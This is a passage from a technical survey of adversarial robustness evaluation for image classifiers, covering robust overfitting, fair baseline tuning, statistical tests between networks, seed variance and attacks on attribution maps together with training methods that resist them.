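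Adversarial accuracy also fell on other datasets, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.3% to about 14.5% on ImageNet, where the results were much noisier. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the decline on CIFAR-10 is severe at a perturbation budget of 8/255 but fairly slight at 2/255.

Robust overfitting is different from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with FGSM loses its resistance to PGD. Testing the network on its training images with a stronger attack is enough to detect catastrophic overfitting. Detecting robust overfitting requires images the network hasn't trained on, but the attack can be the one used in training.

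### How early stopping changes the comparison

The decline matters for comparisons because different papers stop training at different points. TRADES, a 2019 method that many researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD adversarial training, minimises

CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x_adv) )

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean picture. The second measures how much an attack changes the predicted probabilities, and β sets the balance between them. The published TRADES code stops one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate, which is close to the peak. Rice and colleagues ran both methods to the end and recorded accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

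| Training method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

TRADES appears to gain 6.4 points over PGD training when its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's weights) is compared with PGD's final one. If both methods use their best checkpoints, TRADES is 1.8 points behind, and if both use their final ones, it is 0.8 points ahead. Most of the 6.4 points therefore came from stopping early, which can be done with either method.

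Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping matches the gains of almost all the newer methods of the time. Their evidence is strongest for TRADES, which they retrained themselves. They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including cutout and mixup, which alter the training images. None prevented overfitting well enough to replace early stopping.

Some methods do prevent robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one called BETA, which performs about as well as its competitors when all of them stop early but clearly beats them at the last checkpoint. This helps anyone who can't monitor adversarial accuracy during training. But it doesn't mean that BETA can produce a more robust network than the others, so a paper that reported only the last-checkpoint figures would mislead readers.

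### Choosing a checkpoint on held-out images

The "best checkpoint" figures in the table have a flaw, as Rice and colleagues point out. They come from looking at the test set after each epoch and picking the highest score, which partly rewards luck. A sound procedure uses separate images:

1. Before training, set aside some of the training images and never train on them.
2. During training, attack the held-out images regularly and record the network's accuracy.
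3. Keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on those images.
4. Run the final attack on the test images for that checkpoint only.

Choosing a checkpoint using 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images gave a ResNet-18 an adversarial accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, only 0.2 points below the 53.3% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. A thousand images give a rough estimate of accuracy, but all checkpoints are evaluated on the same images, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores and has less effect on the ranking.

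Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy is riskier when accuracy varies widely between epochs. Rice and colleagues also trained a network with 500,000 additional images labelled by another classifier. Its adversarial accuracy averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and peaked at 59.8%. The extra data probably helped, but some of that peak may be due to chance.

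### Weight decay and other neglected settings

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the CIFAR-10 settings used in 21 papers on adversarial training. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, and the batch size (the number of images per weight update) ranged from 32 to 256. Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero during training, was 0.0001 in four papers, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

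These differences in weight decay affect robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy. With PGD adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy was 85.9% at a weight decay of 0.0001 and 86.1% at 0.0005. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.4% to 52.2%, and accuracy under 10-step PGD from 49.5% to 56.6%.

The same team retrained TRADES, which allows a comparison under AutoAttack at 8/255 with the same network design:

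| Training method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads PGD training by 2.2 points at the lower value and 1.6 at the higher one. Its lead grows to 5.1 points if only TRADES uses the better setting, but it falls more than a point behind if only PGD training does.

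A difference in weight decay probably explains why TRADES trailed PGD training in the experiment by Rice and colleagues. They trained with PGD at a weight decay of 0.0005 but ran the public TRADES code, which, according to Pang and colleagues, used 0.0002. In the Pang team's results, PGD training leads by 2.0 points under 10-step PGD with these mismatched settings, close to the 1.8 points that Rice and colleagues found. When both methods use 0.0005, TRADES leads by 0.8 points.

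Other settings matter too. In tests by Pang and colleagues with a ResNet-18:

- Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 53.6% to 50.7%. Raising the learning rate in proportion restored it to 53.4%.
- Replacing the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, with AdamW lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 42.4%. They tried only one initial learning rate for AdamW, so better tuning might narrow the gap.
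- Using fewer attack steps early in training raised clean accuracy by about four points and lowered accuracy under PGD by less than one, which looks like a good bargain. But accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about two points.
- Label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability, added up to 0.7 points under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues advise caution because it can also cause gradient masking.

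The learning rate has a similar effect. When Rice and colleagues started at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the best adversarial accuracy of their ResNet-18 fell from 53.3% to 49.0%. Accuracy rose to 54.0% when they made the first drop to 0.006 instead of 0.01. A researcher who tried several learning rates for a new method and only one for the baseline could easily produce a gain of this size.

### Do the gains survive a fair comparison?

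Some recent papers use the same settings for every method. For example, *Robust Alignment* (2026) trains its networks in most experiments for 110 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, the defaults that Pang and colleagues used. Pan and Yao ran a larger test, a benchmark in which they retrained models with fast adversarial training methods under shared settings and chose every checkpoint using held-out images.

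In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, whether the faster methods beat PGD training depends on the baseline. Ordinary PGD training scored 44.33% under AutoAttack, and 15 of the 19 faster methods beat it, one by only 0.01 points. PGD training with weight averaging, which tests a running average of the weights instead of their latest values, scored 50.49%, and none of the faster methods beat that. Pan and Yao describe weight averaging as part of every method's training, so the ordinary PGD network is presumably the only one without it. With that network as the baseline, part of the faster methods' apparent gain would come from averaging.

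The averaged baseline also came first on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a one-step method called LIET scored 19.88% and the baseline 19.77%. These results largely support the 2020 finding that a simple method with good settings is about as robust as its successors. The successors do save training time, as they were designed to. The three closest to the baseline on CIFAR-10 scored between 49.9% and 50.1% after less than half the training time.

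Giving every method the same settings may suit some methods better than others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead allowed 140 minutes of tuning for every combination of network, dataset and training method. It covers 40 pretrained networks and six small datasets, with further training by either TRADES or PGD-style adversarial training. It fixed β at 1 so that TRADES wouldn't have an extra setting to tune. TRADES still did better overall, especially in large networks, although the two methods were about equal in networks built on attention, the mechanism behind transformers. These results concern pretrained networks, but they support a modest real advantage for TRADES.

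Equal tuning had mixed effects in the related field of certified training, which produces networks whose robustness is easier to prove. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retuned an old baseline, interval bound propagation (IBP), along with its successors. On CIFAR-10, the lead in certified accuracy of a newer method, MTL-IBP, over IBP shrank from the published 0.47 points to 0.13 at 8/255, and from 10.4 points to 8.4 at 2/255.

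The length of training can also favour one method. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, reached about 40–44% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 to 15 epochs, compared with 25–35% for SGD. An image counted as correct only if the model still classified it correctly under attacks in several norms. Models improve faster early on with Muon, so a comparison at epoch 15 could overstate its final advantage. Muon also doesn't prevent robust overfitting, and the paper recommends early stopping based on held-out adversarial accuracy.

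Tuning a baseline fairly takes a lot of work. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast training method, reports that tuning many of the baselines took at least as much time as tuning the new method. It also warns that repeated tuning on the same few datasets can gradually fit methods to the test images, even when researchers use proper validation sets.

### Testing the difference on the same images

Even with a fair baseline, a small gain may be due to chance. One source of chance is the choice of test images. An accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of

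√( p(1 − p) / n )

For an accuracy of 50%, that is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.5 points with 10,000.

Suppose a refinement raises adversarial accuracy from 50% to 52% on 1,000 images. If the two networks had faced separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and the gain would be less than one standard error. But they faced the same images, so it is better to compare the results image by image. The McNemar test does this using only the images on which the networks differ. Let b be the number gained, which only the refined network classifies correctly under attack, and c the number lost, which only the original does. Then

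z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the networks are equally accurate on average, each of these images is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The difference b − c then has a standard deviation of √(b + c), so z says how many standard deviations the observed gain is from zero. Here are two ways to go from 50% to 52%:

| Result under attack | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks correct | 460 | 360 |
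| Only the refined network correct (b) | 60 | 160 |
| Only the original network correct (c) | 40 | 140 |
| Neither correct | 440 | 340 |
| z | 20/√100 = 2.0 | 20/√300 ≈ 1.15 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the gain | 0.0 to 4.0 points | −1.4 to 5.4 points |

By the usual convention, a gain is statistically significant if z is above 1.96. Both cases have a net gain of 20 images, but the case with few changes just passes, with a z of 2.0, while the case with many changes falls far short. Even 2.0 is borderline, because the exact probability that 100 fair coin tosses split 60 to 40 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 5.7%, slightly above the usual 5% limit.

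To measure adversarial accuracy, the evaluator has to attack each network separately with the same settings, and count an image as correct only if the whole attack fails to make the network misclassify it. The test can't correct for a weak attack. If gradient masking prevents the attack from succeeding on 200 vulnerable images in the refined network, z will be large but the conclusion will be wrong.

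Papers usually publish only the two accuracies, which aren't enough to calculate b and c. A file listing each network's result for every image would be enough. The top two ImageNet networks on RobustBench are six images apart. If their results differed on as few as 100 images, with the first network correct on 53 and the second on the other 47, z would be only 0.6.

The 1.96 limit also assumes a single planned comparison. A researcher who tests twenty useless variants on the same images should expect about one to exceed it in one direction or the other. Choosing one variant on held-out images and then testing only that one avoids the problem.

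### Why one pair of networks is not enough

The McNemar test compares two particular networks. A claim about a training method is broader, because the same method produces a different network when the random seed changes. The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and it affects the initial weights, the order of the images and the starting points of the attacks.

In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, for example, FGSM training with a random start varied so much between runs that two runs could easily differ by five percentage points. On 10,000 test images, that is a net difference of 500 images, and even if the networks disagreed on 4,000 images, z would be 7.9. The test would correctly find that one network is better than the other, even though both were trained with the same method.

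An average can hide a failed run. ELLE, a method meant to make the loss more linear near each image, averaged 32.5% in the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce these figures, so someone who trained it only once might have reported that it worked fairly well or that it was useless.

To compare methods, one can train each of them k times and treat each run as one observation. If the standard deviations across runs are s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

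√( s₁²/k + s₂²/k )

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs of a method that softens the training labels. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD averaged 54.91% (standard deviation 0.13), compared with 52.6% (0.18) for ordinary adversarial training. The 2.3-point gain is more than twenty times its standard error of 0.1, so variation between random seeds can't explain it. The five runs don't rule out a badly tuned baseline, though, because poor settings would lower the baseline's accuracy in every run.

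Certified accuracy can vary far more across seeds. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. Clean accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. At a budget of 0.007, the share of images proven robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. This is an extreme case, since the networks had ordinary training and the spread was smaller at neighbouring budgets, but it shows that clean accuracy can be stable across seeds when robustness is not.

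Reporting only the best seed would make matters worse. Le and Cao describe Jordan's earlier finding that seeds with high clean accuracy on one test set did no better than average on another. In their own experiment, the seeds with the most proofs on one half of the MNIST images also did well on the other half, but the relationship was much weaker for photographs of frost on Mars.

Every training run is tested on the same images, so adding runs doesn't remove the error from the choice of images. With 1,000 images and a hundred runs of each method, the average gain would be very precise for those images but could still be off by a percentage point or more for new ones. Using more test images would reduce that error, but it wouldn't help predict how the next training run will turn out.

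## Attacks on attributions and training to resist them

An attack can completely change the explanation of a network's prediction without changing the prediction itself. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imperceptibly altered a photograph that a network correctly classified as a trailer truck. The network still predicted "trailer truck", but the attribution moved from the truck to a cloud above it. A doctor who used such an attribution map to choose a biopsy site could be badly misled.

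### How the attack works

The attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage to the attribution φ without altering the predicted class:

maximise D( φ(x), φ(x + δ) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class for x and x + δ

Here φ is scaled so that its scores sum to 1, and D measures how different two attributions are. The most common version, the top-k attack, takes attribution away from the features that originally ranked highest:

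1. Compute the attribution of the original picture and record the set B of its k highest-scoring features.
2. At the current picture, compute D = −Σ φᵢ over the features in B.
3. Take a step α · sign(∇ₓD), which lowers the total score of those features.
4. Clip the result to within ε of the original picture.
5. Repeat (300 times in the original experiments). Among the pictures along the way that kept the predicted class, return the one with the largest D.

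Other versions move the map's centre of mass as far as possible or raise the scores in a region the attacker chooses, such as the cloud.

The procedure is PGD with a different objective, but step 3 needs the derivative of an attribution, which is usually itself built from derivatives. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear piece, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and the attack on a plain gradient map never leaves its starting point. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation while computing the steps:

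softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

The curve approaches ReLU as β grows. They then tested the altered pictures on the original ReLU network, so the successes are genuine. Zhang and colleagues made a similar substitution when they attacked a version of the ensemble defence without CrossMax. An evaluator who left out the substitution could conclude that a fragile explanation was perfectly stable, which would be another form of gradient masking.

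The attack worked on plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in a test with 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack. CIFAR-10 pictures were more resistant than ImageNet pictures, probably because they have fewer pixel values for the attacker to change.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that these results don't show a fault in the attribution methods. A gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one. That sensitivity changes this much over a short distance, so changing the network is a reasonable remedy.

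### Measuring how far an attribution has moved

Suppose an attack changes the attributions of six features from (0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04) to (0.25, 0.40, 0.10, 0.15, 0.04, 0.06). Each neighbouring pair in the ranking has swapped places. The common measures give very different impressions of this change:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Top-1 intersection | 0 |
| Top-2 intersection | 1 |
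| Top-3 intersection | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.83 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.60 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.90 |

Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring features that stay among the k highest. It depends heavily on k, as the first three rows show. Two unrelated maps of n features would share k/n of their top k by chance, on average. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, that is about 13% of the top 100.

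Spearman's correlation uses the difference dᵢ between each feature's rank before and after:

Spearman = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

All six ranks moved by one, which gives 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of features instead:

Kendall = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (all pairs)

Three of the 15 pairs reversed, so Kendall's correlation is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Both correlations run from −1 to 1. But *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's correlation as the proportion of pairs that keep their order, which would be 12/15 = 0.80 here. Figures from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same version.

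Cosine similarity compares the scores themselves:

cosine = φ(x)·φ(x̃) / ( ‖φ(x)‖₂ × ‖φ(x̃)‖₂ )

It ignores the overall size of the scores, whereas max-sensitivity, the largest distance within a radius, depends on it. Dividing all of a network's class scores by ten would divide its gradients, and therefore its max-sensitivity, by ten, although the heatmaps would look the same and the predictions would not change. Evaluators can avoid this by dividing the distance by ‖φ(x)‖. In the six-feature example, the distance is 0.225, so the relative change is 0.225/0.510 = 0.44.

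### Random noise and worst-case changes

Programs usually estimate max-sensitivity by adding random noise to the input. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses 50 random changes within a radius of 0.1 and takes the largest effect. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also draws 50 samples, but changes each input value by up to 0.2. It reports both the largest relative change and the mean (average sensitivity). The two papers also scale the attributions differently, so their figures aren't comparable.

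The largest effect among 50 random changes to an input can be far below the true maximum. Suppose an attribution responds to changes in only one direction of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072-dimensional input space. A random change points almost entirely in other directions, so it typically has about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, of the effect of a change of the same length in that one direction. The largest of 50 random effects would be about 1/22 of the maximum. Attributions in real networks respond to many directions, which narrows the gap, but an attack is the better way to look for the worst case.

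Like measured adversarial accuracy, attribution similarity under attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case value. It also depends on the attack's objective, since an attack that minimises the scores of the top k features doesn't necessarily find the lowest possible Kendall correlation.

Random noise is still a useful test when no attacker is likely, and its effect can be surprisingly large. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel of ImageNet pictures up or down by 8/255. On average, the attribution maps of the original and altered pictures shared less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels, though the overall shape of the maps changed little.

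### Shifts to neighbouring pixels

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue that such low overlaps are partly an artefact of the measure. If a map highlights three pixels along the edge of a petal and noise moves each highlight one pixel to the right, top-3 intersection falls from 1 to 0. A person would see almost the same explanation, but the measure makes this harmless noise look like a strong attack.

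Their remedy, LENS, takes location into account. In its top-k version, a highlighted pixel counts as preserved if the other map has a highlighted pixel in a small window around it, so the petal example scores 1. Kamath and colleagues adapted Spearman's and Kendall's correlations similarly. They also proposed choosing top pixels that are spread across the picture, so that one bright cluster doesn't fill the list when several parts matter.

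The LENS version of top-k intersection is never lower than the ordinary version, since an exact match also counts as a nearby match. However, LENS also raises the score that unrelated maps get by chance. If the top 100 of 784 MNIST pixels are scattered at random, allowing a shift of one pixel in any direction raises the expected overlap from 13% to about 71%. For 1,000 out of 50,000 pixels, roughly the size of an ImageNet picture, it rises from 2% to about 17%. The objection to ordinary top-k intersection seems right for large pictures, but a high LENS score on small ones may mean very little unless the chance level is also reported.

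Evaluators can also add up the scores within patches before comparing maps. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that process documents. It groups attributions by word and by image patch, so that methods with fine and coarse maps have the same number of scores. Small shifts in attribution then affect the comparison only if they cross a patch border.

### Training against attribution attacks

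Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, extended adversarial training to explanations. Their starting point is that Integrated Gradients can explain the change in loss between two pictures as well as the output for one. Write IG(x, x′) for the contribution of each pixel to the change in loss as the picture moves in a straight line from x to x′. These contributions sum to the total change:

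Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = L(x′) − L(x)

Adding the largest possible sum to the ordinary loss gives L(x) + max( L(x′) − L(x) ) = max L(x′), which is exactly the objective of Mądry and colleagues. So plain adversarial training already controls attributions to some extent, but contributions of +5 and −5 cancel in the sum. The stricter version, IG-NORM, adds up their absolute values instead:

L(x) + λ · max over x′ of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

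In the same example, the sum is 0 and the norm is 10. A variant called IG-SUM-NORM combines the norm with adversarial training:

max over x′ of [ L(x′) + β · ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ ]

Training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that both the attack and the weight update require second derivatives. Chen and colleagues found this training unstable in deep networks. On MNIST, the attribution term was still 10 to 20 when training ended, while the classification loss was about 1. They conclude that training hadn't minimised the attribution term very effectively.

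**Input-gradient alignment.** Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, train the gradient to resemble the picture. Let g(x) be the gradient of the correct class's score. If g stays close to the picture throughout the allowed region, it can't change much, because the picture itself changes only slightly:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 · max over δ of ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε

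To encourage this, they add the following term to the cross-entropy loss on attacked pictures:

log( 1 + exp( d(g, x) − d(g*, x) ) ), where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity

g* is the gradient of the highest-scoring wrong class. Minimising the term pulls the correct class's gradient towards the image and pushes g* away from it.

One objection to the method is that pixel brightness is a poor guide to importance. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) note in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* that it fails for dark objects on bright backgrounds. For such images, the loss trains the network to respond to the background, so even a faithful explanation would highlight the wrong region.

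**Weighted changes.** Sarkar and colleagues instead add two terms to adversarial training. One uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to concentrate the correct class's attribution on a few pixels and spread the highest-scoring wrong class's attribution evenly. The other penalises changes in a pixel's attribution according to their direction and the pixel's original score A. The penalty for a change ΔA is |ΔA| if it has the opposite sign to A, and |A × ΔA| if it has the same sign. For a pixel with a score of 0.40, the penalty is 0.10 for a drop of 0.10 and 0.04 for a rise of 0.10. For a pixel with a score of 0.04, the penalty for the same rise is only 0.004.

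They compute ΔA by applying Integrated Gradients between the original and altered pictures, and treat the result as equal to the difference between the two pictures' ordinary attributions, each computed from a black baseline. The two quantities are equal for a linear network, but not in general, because Integrated Gradients depends on the path between the pictures. The loss therefore controls an approximation of the change a user would see.

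### Results on photographs of flowers

All three teams tested their methods on Flower, a set of photographs in 17 classes. These results are for the same small residual network, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks on predictions and attributions:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Top-1,000 intersection | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% | 0.498 |
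| PGD adversarial training | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% | 0.778 |
| IG-NORM | 85.29% | 24.26% | 64.68% | 0.759 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% | 0.797 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 83.09% | 51.47% | 69.50% | 0.812 |

Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training, which raises top-1,000 intersection by 48 points without any term for attributions. IG-SUM-NORM adds another 10. If it were compared only with the ordinary network, all 58 points would seem to come from the new method. IG-NORM does better than adversarial training on one attribution measure and worse on the other, so reporting only top-k intersection would not show that its results are mixed.

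The differences in accuracy are less certain than their decimal places imply, because Chen and colleagues' test set has only 136 images. Under attack, IG-SUM-NORM classifies just seven more of them correctly than PGD training does. Chen and colleagues describe their attribution figures as averages, but Sarkar and colleagues report the same figures as medians and say that their own are medians too. If Chen and colleagues' figures are averages, the three-point gain in overlap in the last row compares a median with an average.

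Both terms in the last method seem to have much the same effect. Top-1,000 intersection was 67.95% with only the concentration term and 68.41% with only the weighted-change term. Sarkar and colleagues also asked ten people which method's map was truest to the object. On Flower, 70% of the choices went to their method and none to adversarial training. This is evidence that the maps look more plausible, but not that they are more faithful.

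Using a larger network changed the results more than some of the specialized losses did. With a wide residual network, WRN-28-10, plain PGD training reached a top-1,000 intersection of 80.84%, well above every figure in the table. Input-gradient alignment on the same network reached 79.84%, but its adversarial accuracy was only 33.08%, against 69.85% for PGD training. Singh and colleagues list alignment's much higher intersection beside the 66.33% for IG-SUM-NORM, but the IG-SUM-NORM result comes from the smaller network. The method of Sarkar and colleagues reached 95.50% on the large network, still much better than PGD training.

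The evidence for alignment is stronger on CIFAR-10, where Singh and colleagues report a top-k intersection of 92.90%, compared with 69.00% for PGD training. Plain adversarial training can also make attributions less stable, as it did on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where it lowered the intersection from 60.43% to 39.67%. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had more stable attributions on smaller datasets but not on larger ones, so results on small images or a few flower classes may not hold on ImageNet.

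### Checks on the training gains

A gain in attribution stability can reverse when the test uses a different attribution method. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, IG-SUM-NORM scored 72.08% and PGD training 46.12% when Chen and colleagues tested with Integrated Gradients, the attribution method in IG-SUM-NORM's loss. When they attacked and measured plain gradients instead, IG-SUM-NORM scored 54.91% and PGD training 58.37%. Testing only with the attribution method used in training is as weak as testing only with the attack used in training.

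Tuning can also inflate the gain. Chen and colleagues trained IG-NORM on MNIST with ten settings for the number of segments in the numerical integral. Top-100 intersection ranged from 59.70% to 71.36%, with no steady trend as the number of segments increased. They reported the best setting, which beat PGD training (62.56%) by 8.8 points, but the average over all ten settings beat it by only 5.1. More segments should make the integral more accurate, so much of the variation probably comes from chance differences between training runs.

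A stronger baseline can make the gain almost disappear. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, compared several methods under the same attribution attack. Their own earlier method, IGR, adds a penalty to TRADES for any fall in cosine similarity between the original and altered attributions:

λ · ( 1 − cos( IG(x), IG(x̃) ) )

They chose cosine similarity because it tends to rise with Kendall's correlation, which has no useful gradient. These are the Kendall correlations after the attack:

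| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 0.185 | 0.152 | 0.558 |
| IG-NORM | 0.156 | 0.345 | 0.581 |
| Input-gradient alignment | 0.144 | 0.208 | 0.688 |
| TRADES | 0.213 | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| TRADES with IGR | 0.454 | 0.657 | 0.694 |

On CIFAR-10, IGR beats PGD training by 0.136, but TRADES alone achieves all but 0.004 of that gain. IGR's penalty clearly helps on the two simpler datasets. An attribution method built on TRADES therefore needs plain TRADES as its control, trained with the same weight decay and stopping rule.

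Papers often measure attribution stability only on the images that each network classifies correctly. That makes sense for one network, but two networks will usually classify different sets of images correctly. The fairest way to compare them is to use only the images that both classify correctly and to report how many were excluded.

### Upper bounds on the change

Attacks can miss the worst case, so Wang and Kong calculated a limit on it. Let H be the matrix that holds the derivative of every attribution score with respect to every input number. If the attribution changes linearly within the allowed region, then for any change with an ℓ2 size of at most ε

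‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ξ · ε

where ξ is the largest singular value of H, meaning the greatest factor by which H can stretch a vector. For plain gradients, H contains the network's second derivatives, or curvature, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tries to reduce through training. For ℓ∞ changes, the bound becomes

ε · √( Σ |Pᵢⱼ| ), with P = HHᵀ in their notation

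A limit T on the distance also limits the angle between the attributions, provided T is no larger than ‖φ(x)‖₂:

cosine ≥ √( 1 − T² / ‖φ(x)‖₂² )

In the six-feature example, a limit of T = 0.225 guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 0.897. The actual value was 0.902, so the guarantee is quite tight there.

The bound's weak point is its assumption of linearity. Under ℓ2 attacks, up to 6.2% of attacked attributions on MNIST and 0.42% on CIFAR-10 fell outside the bound. Wang and Kong then multiplied the bound by a correction factor for each image, based on the change they measured in the worst direction. No attack they tested exceeded the corrected bound, but this does not prove that none could. The CIFAR-10 test also used a budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual ℓ2 budget.

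The bounds are also too loose to show which CIFAR-10 training method is best. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the attributions of the PGD-trained network moved by 0.406 on average. Another method would be provably more stable by this measure only if its upper bound were below 0.406, and the lowest upper bound is 0.478. The distances also depend on the size of each network's gradients. On MNIST, PGD training has a much smaller average distance than TRADES with IGR (0.346 against 1.299), but also a much lower Kendall correlation.

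*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* uses a method similar to randomized smoothing. It averages the attribution over random noise and derives a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averaged attributions of the original and perturbed images. The guarantee applies to the averaged attribution, so it doesn't show that the network's ordinary attribution is stable.

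### Methods that remove features, and LIME's sampling noise

LIME and similar methods work by removing parts of the input, so their stability depends mainly on how fast the network's output can change. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derived a bound for several such methods. If a network's output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, and the method replaces removed features with fixed values, then

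‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ 2√n · L · ‖x − x′‖₂

for n features. This covers occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, and Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the others. Some versions fill the gaps with values that are likely given the remaining features. Their bound is larger because a small change in the remaining features can also change what fills the gaps.

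The factor 2√n is about 111 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so the limit is often too high to be useful. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is conservative, but their experiments support its main implication that networks trained with more weight decay have more stable Shapley values. A refinement that happens to use more weight decay could therefore improve attribution stability even if its special loss had no effect.

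The formula doesn't cover LIME directly, because LIME's behaviour depends on how it weights altered copies of the input and on other settings. LIME's sampling also adds noise. *SAM* (2020) found that changing only the random seed can noticeably alter an attribution. Evaluators need to measure this noise before they conclude that the input or the training caused a difference between two maps.

For a single picture, they can run LIME several times with different seeds and compute the mean squared distance between pairs of runs, D(x, x). They then do the same for the altered picture, and between runs on the two pictures. If the runs are independent, the squared change in the underlying attribution is

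D(x, x̃) − ½ · [ D(x, x) + D(x̃, x̃) ]

Suppose the original network has a distance of 0.050 between the two pictures and 0.040 between repeated runs on either one, while the refined network has distances of 0.030 and 0.021. Without correction, refinement appears to reduce instability by 40%. Subtracting the distance between repeated runs leaves 0.010 and 0.009, a reduction of only 10%, so most of the apparent gain came from less noise in LIME's estimates.

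This correction doesn't work for rank measures, but repeated runs still give a reference point. If two runs on the same unaltered picture share only 70% of their top patches, an overlap of 65% after a perturbation is a small drop. More samples reduce the noise, and using the same random masks for the original and perturbed pictures cancels part of it. The patch borders should also stay fixed, because a slight change in the picture could otherwise move them and change the scores even if the network's response were the same.

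## Two 2026 comparisons of how training affects attribution stability

Unlike LIME's sampling noise, which comes from the explanation method, much of the instability in gradient attributions comes from the network, so a change in training can reduce it. Two studies from 2026 kept the attribution methods fixed and varied the training. In one, adversarial training made attributions more stable. In the other, it improved one measure of stability and worsened another. How the second measure is built may explain part of the conflict.

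### Why gradient attributions change

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trace the instability to curvature. They use a network with a single unit,

f(x) = H(w·x)

where w is a list of weights and H is a smooth activation function. Their derivation has four steps:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient attribution is φ(x) = H′(w·x) · w.
2. If the input moves from x to x′, the attribution therefore changes by |H′(w·x′) − H′(w·x)| × ‖w‖.
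3. By the mean value theorem, the difference between the two slopes is at most max|H″| × |w·(x′ − x)|.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·(x′ − x)| is at most ‖w‖ × ‖x′ − x‖.

Putting these together gives

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

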